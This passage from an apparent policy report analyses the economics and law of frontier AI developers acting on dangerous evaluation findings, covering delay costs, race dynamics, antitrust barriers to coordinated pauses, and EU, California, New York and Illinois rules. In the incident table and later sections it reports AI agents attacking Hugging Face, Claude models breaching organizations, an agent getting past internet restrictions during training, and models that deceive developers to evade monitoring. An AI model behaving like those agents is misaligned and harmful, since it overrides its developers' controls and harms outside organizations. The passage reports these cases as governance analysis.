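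After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two announcements in nine days did not establish a pattern across the industry. The later cases strengthen the evidence that such incidents happen, but they still come mostly from two companies. They show that developers can choose to stop valuable work, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how often developers do so, or of what they do when a warning stays private.

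The table compares the alarms for which the company's response is public.

| Alarm in 2026 | Who raised it | What the company's rule required | What the company did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced weapon-makers | Anthropic's own assessment | Wider protections if the model reached CB-2 | Judged that the model had not reached CB-2 | Published with the finding on June 9 |
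| OpenAI's agents misbehaved during tests and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's staff and monitoring from May; Hugging Face on July 16 | A review of the safeguards | Stopped the test; paused some training for two weeks and the largest run until August 28 | 22 days from the June 27 alert to stopping the test |
| Claude models breached three organizations | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic's account cites no rule | Stopped cyber evaluations; paused riskier training for several weeks | Stopped evaluations on the day of discovery, at least 12 weeks after the first breach |
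| GPT-6 Astra might have Critical cyber capability | OpenAI's internal tests and experts | Extra safeguards while the model approached Critical; a halt at Critical until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards | Paused work that did not meet new controls; released the model with restricted cyber functions | Announced within a day; rollout began 27 days later |
| An OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during training | OpenAI | A review of the safeguards | Stopped the run; paused other work with tools on its most capable models | Within 5 days |
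| GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its tasks | OpenAI's internal tests | Sufficient safeguards before release | Shelved the October release | Press reported the decision on September 28 |

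## When does it pay a developer to act on a bad finding?

No rule required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Another developer might have released it because its managers had different values or faced different incentives. Laws, auditors and rivals can change those incentives.

### Comparing the two costs

A developer that cares only about money will act on a bad finding if

D + S + G < e × F + B + T

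The left side is the cost of acting:

- D is the direct cost of the delay, such as paying for staff and chips while the new model earns nothing.
- S is the profit on sales that go to rivals during the delay.
- G is the ground the company loses to rivals in the longer term, for example because it also starts later on its next model.

The right side is the expected cost of ignoring the finding:

- e is the chance that someone discovers what the company did and that a regulator or court then penalizes it.
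- F is the penalty.
- B is the part of the expected harm that the company itself would bear, through damage to its own systems or payments to victims.
- T is the expected loss of trust among customers, staff and investors.

The chance of a penalty, e, is the chance that an auditor discovers a company ignored a finding, multiplied by the chance that the regulator punishes a case it hears about. If these are 60% and 50%, e is 30%. Better audits raise only the first chance.

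Companies rarely publish what a delay costs them. Amodei has said that holding back the first version of Claude for about six months had real commercial consequences, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. In November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He called this "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic will make up some of the time because its smaller research projects have continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

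In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer has an annual turnover of $40 billion. Acting on a finding would cost it $2 billion: $0.5 billion in direct costs and $1.5 billion in sales and competitive position lost to rivals. If it ignores the finding, it has a 50% chance of being penalized. The table leaves out B and T for now. The fines in its first two rows are similar in size to the maximum fines in California and the European Union.

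| Situation | Cost of acting | Expected penalty for ignoring | Does acting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1 million | $2 billion | $0.5 million | No |
| Fine of 3% of turnover ($1.2 billion) | $2 billion | $0.6 billion | No |
| Fine of 12% of turnover ($4.8 billion) | $2 billion | $2.4 billion | Yes |
| Ban for one year from a market that brings in $5 billion of profit | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
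| Fine of 3% of turnover, and rivals wait too | $0.5 billion | $0.6 billion | Yes |

Delay would cost the company 4,000 times the expected cost of the $1 million fine. The 3% fine would be smaller than the cost of delay even if enforcement were certain, so better detection alone would not make it large enough. With an even chance of enforcement, the fine has to exceed $4 billion, or 10% of turnover. But if rivals also wait, the 3% fine is enough, because the company then loses only its direct costs.

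Real managers may not calculate this well. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that overconfidence is common in young industries with many start-ups. A founder who is sure the model is safe will set B close to zero whatever the evaluators report. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, which could gain from his proposals for compulsory insurance, but his account of these incentives draws on a long economic literature on accidents.

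### Why private and public interests diverge

Suppose that ignoring the finding creates a 2% chance of a disaster that costs $200 billion. The expected harm is $4 billion, twice the cost of the delay. The public would therefore be better off if the company waited, but the company may still prefer to go ahead.

Most of the harm would fall on people who have no dealings with the company. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt outsiders. Customers who think a product is dangerous can refuse to buy it or demand a lower price, which gives the seller some reason to be careful even without lawsuits. The owner of a hospital network that criminals attack with someone else's AI model has no such influence. Trout's 2025 examples of harm to outsiders include a model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. The attack on Hugging Face the next year was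 similar, though less severe.

A company also cannot pay for damage beyond its assets. If the developer has $50 billion, a $200 billion disaster can cost it only $50 billion, even if a court orders it to compensate everyone. B is then at most $1 billion (2% of $50 billion). Adding the $0.6 billion expected from the 3% fine gives $1.6 billion, still less than the cost of waiting. If the developer had $80 billion to lose, the total would be $2.2 billion, and waiting would pay. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, so the limit may matter less for the richest developers than for their smaller competitors. The calculation assumes that victims can prove what caused the disaster and recover all their losses.

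According to Trout, studies of environmental damage provide strong evidence that companies take less care when they could not pay for the harm they might cause. Limited assets can also lead a company to take more care, because a company near bankruptcy may be spending money on precautions that would otherwise go to victims. That effect is weak for rare catastrophes, the kind that capability thresholds are meant to prevent. The prospect of a government bailout would further reduce the company's expected loss.

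Finally, a company that acts on a finding may have to pay for research that also helps its rivals. Suppose a new safeguard costs $100 million to develop and is worth $60 million to each of five developers. It would be worth $300 million to them together, but none would pay for it alone if the others could copy it. Competition makes this worse because each company has fewer sales to spread the fixed cost over. Companies also share reputational damage, since a serious AI disaster would reduce trust in the whole industry and the company that caused it would bear only part of that loss.

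### Why a company might prefer not to know

Safety frameworks require a developer to act when it finds that its model has crossed a threshold. A developer that never finds this out can keep selling the model and still claim to follow its policy.

In the same example, suppose there is a 30% chance that an untested model is dangerous. If the company tests the model and finds the danger, a strict regulator makes it delay the release, which costs it $2 billion. If the company doesn't test, it sells the model and bears only its own share of the risk, which costs it $1 billion on average if the model is dangerous. Testing therefore leaves the company worse off by 30% of the $1 billion difference, or $300 million on average, not counting the cost of the tests.

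A heavier fine for ignoring findings makes this problem worse unless there is also a penalty for not testing. Under the 3% fine, the company would ignore the finding and expect to lose $1.6 billion, so learning about the danger would cost it $180 million on average (30% of $0.6 billion). A fine large enough to make it wait would raise that average cost to $300 million.

The company could weaken its tests without cancelling them. It could give the model a small token budget, stop elicitation early or schedule the hardest tests for after the launch, and each decision would look like a routine way to save time or money. There is no public proof that a developer has done this deliberately, and Anthropic's July search of its old test runs is evidence of the opposite attitude. But outsiders would struggle to tell deliberate neglect from the honest mistakes that also make tests miss dangerous capabilities.

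One remedy is to make testing mandatory. In June, Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November, he also wanted companies to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally. Such a rule has to set how hard evaluators must try, or a company can comply with a weak test.

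A regulator can also penalize companies for not testing their models. In the illustration, that penalty would have to exceed $600 million if the chance of enforcement were 50%. A simpler rule would treat any model without an adequate test as having crossed the threshold. The company would then gain nothing from ignorance, but a small developer that could not afford the tests might have to add expensive safeguards to a harmless model.

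Protecting candid reporting reduces the risk a developer takes by learning of a problem. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established practice. They also want to avoid leaving a gap in liability. The protection should therefore cover finding and reporting a problem, but not a later decision to launch anyway. Otherwise, a company could report a danger and keep selling the model without legal risk.

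### A race between two developers

Suppose developers A and B both learn that their new models have crossed a cyber threshold. Each must decide whether to wait or continue, without knowing what the other will do. The costs come from the illustration. Waiting costs a company $0.5 billion if both wait and $2 billion if only one does. Continuing costs $1.6 billion on average in fines and risk, but a company that continues alone also wins $0.6 billion of business from the one that waits. The table shows the results in billions of dollars, with A's result first.

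| | B waits | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | −0.5, −0.5 | −2.0, −1.0 |
| A continues | −1.0, −2.0 | −1.6, −1.6 |

If B waits, A does better by waiting too, because it loses $0.5 billion instead of $1 billion. If B continues, A does better by continuing. Each company therefore waits only if it expects the other to wait. Both would prefer to wait together, but if each starts out suspecting that the other will continue, neither has a reason to be the first to wait.

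With these numbers, A should wait if it thinks B is more than 44% likely to wait. Waiting becomes harder to justify as the number of rivals grows. Suppose A has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of waiting, and it takes only one that continues to win A's customers. The chance that all four wait is 41%, which is below the 44% threshold, so A continues even though it thinks each rival will probably wait.

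The outcome depends heavily on how much business a company could take from a waiting rival by continuing alone. If it could take more than $1.1 billion, it would continue whatever the rival did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Each company would break an agreement to wait even if it were certain that the other would keep it, so the companies would need an outside penalty for continuing. In the game shown in the table, however, reliable proof that the other company has stopped would be enough, without a penalty.

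*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives some evidence that the leading developers are in one of these kinds of race. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to humanity, published a letter asking all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. According to Felstead, none could be confident that the others would follow. Each company may also believe that it is the most careful, and so that the world is safer if it stays ahead.

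Anthropic has described its own position much as the table does. In an essay on recursive self-improvement, it wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and argued that pausing alone would mostly change who was in front. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did, and to help that project instead. Developers risk little by making such promises until someone can check whether the conditions hold.

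Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company sometimes waits without such proof. Google released four new models in the weeks before Amodei announced the delay. But a company that delays alone will probably wait less time than it would if its rivals stopped too.

### Attempts to coordinate in 2026

In July, employees of the leading developers tried to change what their companies expected of one another with a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By July 28, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Employees cannot bind their companies, but their support can make waiting easier for a company that fears losing staff to a faster rival.

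Amodei's September 12 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", went further. It proposed embedded evaluators first, then coordination among developers in democratic countries, and finally an agreement that included authoritarian governments. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how the second step might work. Developers would agree on checkpoints. For example, a model with a certain hacking ability would have to pass specified safety tests before anyone developed it further. Developers might also limit the computing power used for training or the use of AI to improve AI.

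Altman agreed within hours that developers needed to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied on September 15 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and that he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. President Trump preferred what he called "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The White House Accord of September 29 has no formal enforcement mechanism. In the terms of the game, companies can say under the accord that they will be careful, but it gives them little proof that the others will be.

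On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, which put more weight on legislation. He proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, except for safety work. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before each further step. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that no new law had followed in the eleven weeks since the first essay.

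If a law bound every American developer, each would lose less by waiting, as in the last row of the table of fines. The law would not bind Chinese developers, whose models Amodei thinks are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to half of that lead if it delayed American progress by the full 90 days. This is partly why he rejects a complete pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders consider a slowdown inadequate and have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

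Other critics think the proposals would mainly protect the companies that support them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the same case and adds that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic's business. The objection is a good reason to exempt small developers whose models are far from any threshold, but a weaker argument against rules for frontier models, which only a few large companies can afford to build.

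### The antitrust problem

Even if companies all want to wait, antitrust law may not let them agree to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements, including simple deals to restrict output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. A joint promise not to develop or release models looks a lot like a deal to restrict output.

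Courts may not accept safety as a defense even under the rule of reason. Felstead discusses a 1978 case in which an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. A court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but a company would have to litigate for years to find out.

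The legal risk depends on how the pause works. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a dangerous-capability test stops work on it and notifies the others, who then pause similar models until they meet agreed safety standards. Felstead compares several versions. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little assurance that anyone else will stop. A formal contract gives much more assurance but carries the greatest risk. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's bad result would still restrict another company's output. The commitments, notifications and checks that assure companies the others will pause would also give a plaintiff the evidence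 needed for a case.

On September 18, four consumers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption, and the plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew the risk. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a judge refused in November to let SpaceXAI separate its case from the others'. The ruling was procedural and does not establish that any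 agreement existed.

The plaintiffs want triple damages, which could change the companies' incentives. If coordinating added more than $0.5 billion to each company's expected legal costs, waiting together would cost more than $1 billion. Each company would then do better by continuing while the other waited, and the agreement would collapse.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The headline quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects that the companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President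 Biden, argues that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. Under his successor, the department has offered to meet any developer with a concern.

Kanter's argument is convincing for some kinds of cooperation. In 2014, the two agencies stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and developers could probably share test methods and incident reports on similar terms. They could also fund safety research together while setting their own release dates, which would spread the cost of safeguards that any of them could copy. But the 2014 statement does not cover agreements about when to train or release models, which are the ones that would reduce what developers lose by waiting. Felstead suggests that the agencies issue new guidance. He considers a statute the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal duty to stop at a threshold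 are not conspiring.

### Is self-interest already enough?

Some people think that T in the formula is large, and that a developer therefore has enough commercial reason to act without new penalties or agreements. Customers in medicine, finance and defense need to trust a model before they rely on it, so Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to encourage investment and adoption. Skilled staff can also choose to work elsewhere.

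Amodei calls the resulting competition a "race to the top". In the second essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes thousands of job candidates, many of whom joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice there. He asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission and stayed competitive. Karpf (2026), a critic of the company, wrote in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was winning the AI race.

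The best public example is Altman's promise to admit embedded evaluators, which came within hours of Anthropic's. The delays of Astra and Muse and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also show that developers will sometimes give up sales when the law doesn't require it.

This evidence has weaknesses. The account of the job candidates comes from Anthropic, which benefits from it, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think the company wants to hear it. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise, but its evaluators have received much narrower access, so competition may reward companies more for announcing a practice than for carrying it out. Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough. He wrote in September that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", and in November that only a law can ensure that every company complies.

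Economic theory partly supports the optimists. Trout reports that when products are close substitutes, companies may compete so hard on safety that they take more care than is worthwhile. But this requires customers to see how safe each product is, and reputation becomes less effective as competition increases. Published audits could make safety easier to compare. They would help least with models that a company uses only internally, because customers don't choose between those. For example, an internal OpenAI model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and this could hurt OpenAI's reputation only once people knew the agents belonged to OpenAI.

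## What do laws and official agreements require?

Frontier developers face legal as well as commercial pressure. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The US federal government has so far relied on a voluntary accord. A developer with a bad test result has very different choices under each of these laws and the accord.

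### Disclosing, keeping promises and meeting a standard

These laws and agreements impose three kinds of duty that people often confuse. A duty to disclose requires a company to publish or report what it tested and found. A duty to follow its own framework makes the company's published promises legally binding, whatever they are. A duty to meet an external standard holds the company to a limit on risk set by a legislature or regulator.

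Suppose that two weeks before launch, tests show the cyber model can break into hardened networks on its own. The company's framework calls for safeguards that will take three months to build.

| Duty | What the company must do | What it may still lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Publish a truthful summary of the result | Launch on schedule without the safeguards |
| Follow its own framework | Build the safeguards first, or change the framework | Launch under a weaker framework, or reasonably judge that the model has not crossed the threshold |
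| Meet an external standard | Reduce the risk as far as the law requires, whatever its framework promises | Launch if it can show the regulator that other safeguards are enough |

Disclosure changes the company's decision only if customers, investors or the press react to what they read. A duty to follow a framework is stronger, but the company controls what the framework contains. It can make vague promises or rewrite precise ones when they become inconvenient. A company can't lower an external standard by itself, but such a standard is hard to write because evaluators don't yet agree on how to measure many of the capabilities it would cover.

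### The rules side by side

The table answers the same five questions for each law or agreement.

| Instrument | Must the developer test? | Must an outsider audit? | Who sees the results? | Must the developer act on a bad finding? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with state-of-the-art methods | No, but the European Commission may evaluate the model | The Commission's AI Office | Yes, it must mitigate the risk; the Commission can demand restriction or withdrawal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
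| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions | The AI Office; the public sometimes gets a summary | Yes, it may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable | None of its own; the Act's fines still apply |
| California SB 53 | As its own framework provides | No | The public gets summaries; the state gets confidential summaries about internal use | Only as its own framework requires | $1 million per violation |
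| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | The state gets annual reports on approved verifiers' methods | No | For auditors, removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |
| New York RAISE Act | As its own framework provides | No | Much as in California | Only as its own framework requires | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As its own framework provides | Yes, every year from 2028 | The public and the state get a redacted audit report | Only as its own framework requires | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
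| White House Accord | It promises to monitor capabilities | It promises to use an outside auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board | It promises to fix problems | None |

The three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". That threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the EU's rules cover more models.

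The state laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under these laws without threatening severe harm as OpenAI defines it. An auditor should check that the framework a company uses to comply with the law also covers these smaller disasters.

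### California makes companies keep their promises

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework on ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and internal use. The act itself sets no thresholds and prescribes no tests. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and then checks their claims. The report concludes that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

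The duty to comply makes some existing promises legally binding. If OpenAI's framework under SB 53 includes its instruction to halt development at the Critical level, ignoring that instruction would break California law as well as company policy. But a company may publish a separate framework for SB 53 instead of using its voluntary policy, so an auditor must first establish which promises are legally binding. The duty may also discourage companies from making strict promises, since the state can penalize them for breaking a promise but not for choosing a modest one.

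Under SB 53, a company that no longer wants to keep a promise can change its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change or accept the justification. The act would allow changes like Anthropic's 2026 decisions to drop its pledge to pause and to redefine its novel-weapons threshold. It does not make clear whether a company could change its framework, launch a model the next day and publish the change a few weeks later. A court might hold that the published version binds the company until it publishes another.

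The company might instead decide that its model has not crossed the threshold. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception is fair, because test results near a threshold are often ambiguous. But it also lets a developer choose the conclusion that suits it when results are ambiguous, as long as it can defend its reasoning.

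By the time it releases a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments for models it uses internally, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries. A California Legislature analysis shows that late amendments removed the internal-use assessments from public disclosure.

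Those amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required audits starting in 2030, leaving time for the auditing industry to grow. The final act does not require audits, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

### Which incidents must a company report?

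Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to California within 15 days. If someone's life is in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The category is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines by the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, does not seem to have come close to either threshold.

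One other definition might apply, under which a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. This holds only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit such behavior. OpenAI's agents were in a test of hacking ability rather than deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the test exception applies. A similar attack with no injuries might therefore legally go unreported. The legislature's late amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

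The state can also learn of a problem from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or certain colleagues. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

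The list does not include outside evaluators. An OpenAI employee who told METR about a danger would have to look for protection in another law or in the company's contract with METR. Illinois has a similar list that also includes its emergency management agency, while New York's act has no equivalent section. A law that relies on outside audits would work better if staff could speak to the auditor without risking their jobs.

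### New York follows California, with a stronger office

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses most of the same text as California's law. It also lets companies set the thresholds and requires no audit. But developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their framework, and must report critical incidents within 72 hours.

New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the act, with developers sharing the cost. The office can write rules and consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks or more information after an incident. Because the office can ask for better information without waiting for the legislature, it can respond when the law becomes outdated, which can happen quickly in this field. However, the act gives it no explicit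 power to set capability thresholds or stop a release.

### What will an Illinois auditor check?

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. It was the first state law to require developers to hire an independent auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to be audited every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and may hire a different one the next year. The law includes none of the four changes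 that made auditors in Gujarat more honest.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's whole section on frameworks. The company must have a framework that covers the required subjects, and must have followed it. It must also have published accurate reports about its models, made no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and redacted only what was necessary to protect things like trade secrets or public safety. The company has to give the auditor unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act, so the auditor can compare them with the redacted ones.

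The act guarantees the auditor access to "materials" that are reasonably necessary, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking copies. The act does not require the auditor to test a model. An auditor could argue that checking a risk assessment requires access to the model itself, but a company could reply that its records are enough. If the company prevails, the auditor would confirm that staff ran the tests the framework describes but would not learn whether those tests could have missed the danger.

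The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the act's requirements, assess the company's internal controls, and explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Where there are departures, it must recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

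For the cyber model, the result would depend on what the company had promised. If the company launched it without safeguards its framework required, the auditor's report would give the attorney general evidence of a violation. If the framework required only "appropriate" safeguards and the company thought it had them, the auditor might consider them weak and still find that the company had substantially complied. The company could then ignore any advice to improve them, because no clause requires it to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

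A company that never hired an auditor would face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a single audit at their second assurance level would cost at least that much. Each repeated refusal could cost $3 million, and the company would also have to explain the missing report to the public.

An annual audit can come too late, because the auditor may be assessing a model released in January when the company is already using far more capable ones. The audit could still show that the company breaks its own rules, which would be useful for judging its next release.

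State officials may see no more of the report than the public does. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted version, though the company must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some of them, perhaps during an investigation. If officials had a right to read them routinely, they could check the redactions without first suspecting a violation.

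### California's rules for auditors

Illinois requires audits but has no system for approving auditors. California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject on September 9, 2026, is building such a system but does not require audits.

California's SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary credential for AI auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations if they show expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence, and must set procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their work or fail to follow proper standards. These organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Under the law, no developer has to hire one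 or undergo an audit to operate in California.

Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California from January 1, 2029, according to Mondaq. They may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or personal interest would be likely to affect their judgment. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company. This rule does not bar such people from auditing other developers.

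An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework would probably count, but measuring how well a model attacks a practice network might not, unless it was part of such a check. California could therefore supervise audits of procedures more closely than the capability tests those audits rely on.

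A covered audit must produce a report on any deficiencies, how to remedy them and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The main legal incentive to commission one is in SB 813, which makes an audit to the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version went further, presuming that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care.

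On September 18, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought several deadlines forward. The agency must now publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, instead of January 1, 2028, and the auditor registry should open during 2027. The order also asked the agency to work with national experts on four possible changes:

- placing approved verifiers inside frontier companies
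- having them verify companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- creating a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models
- extending incident reports to cover loss of control

The recommendations were due at the governor's office by November 16 but do not appear to have been public by early December. Independent verification of risk assessments would fill the largest gap in SB 53, which is that the state relies on a company's summary of its own findings. A new reporting rule could also cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, even if nobody was hurt. Neither change alone would require a developer to withhold a dangerous model.

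Other states are at an earlier stage. Connecticut has chosen to pilot verification organizations. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors, and lawmakers may consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### Europe can demand changes

The EU's AI Act comes closest to an external standard. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. A company cannot avoid these duties by choosing not to test or by leaving a danger out of its framework.

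Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can ask for documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request technical access that may include source code. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can tell the developer to mitigate that risk. It can also tell a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

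The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, supplies false information, denies access for an evaluation or refuses to take a measure the Commission has requested. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with annual worldwide turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in California.

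Under these rules, the company with the cyber model could not solve its problem by rewriting its framework. It could still launch the model if it believed that other measures had reduced the risk enough, because the Act does not require approval before release. The Commission would then have to investigate and might first discuss remedies with the company. Intervening after release can work for a model that runs on the developer's servers, where the company can add safeguards or cut off access. But if the developer has published the model's parameters, a recall can't retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

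The Act's wording is also general enough that a developer and the Commission could both accept the duty to use state-of-the-art tests but disagree about whether a budget of 10 million tokens meets it. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way.

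A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in a framework, and may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the model meets them. The AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model, which must include available findings from outside evaluators. This gives European officials more evidence than Illinois officials will automatically receive.

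The Code also calls for independent external evaluation in addition to the company's own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The company can show that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the Code's risk assessment.
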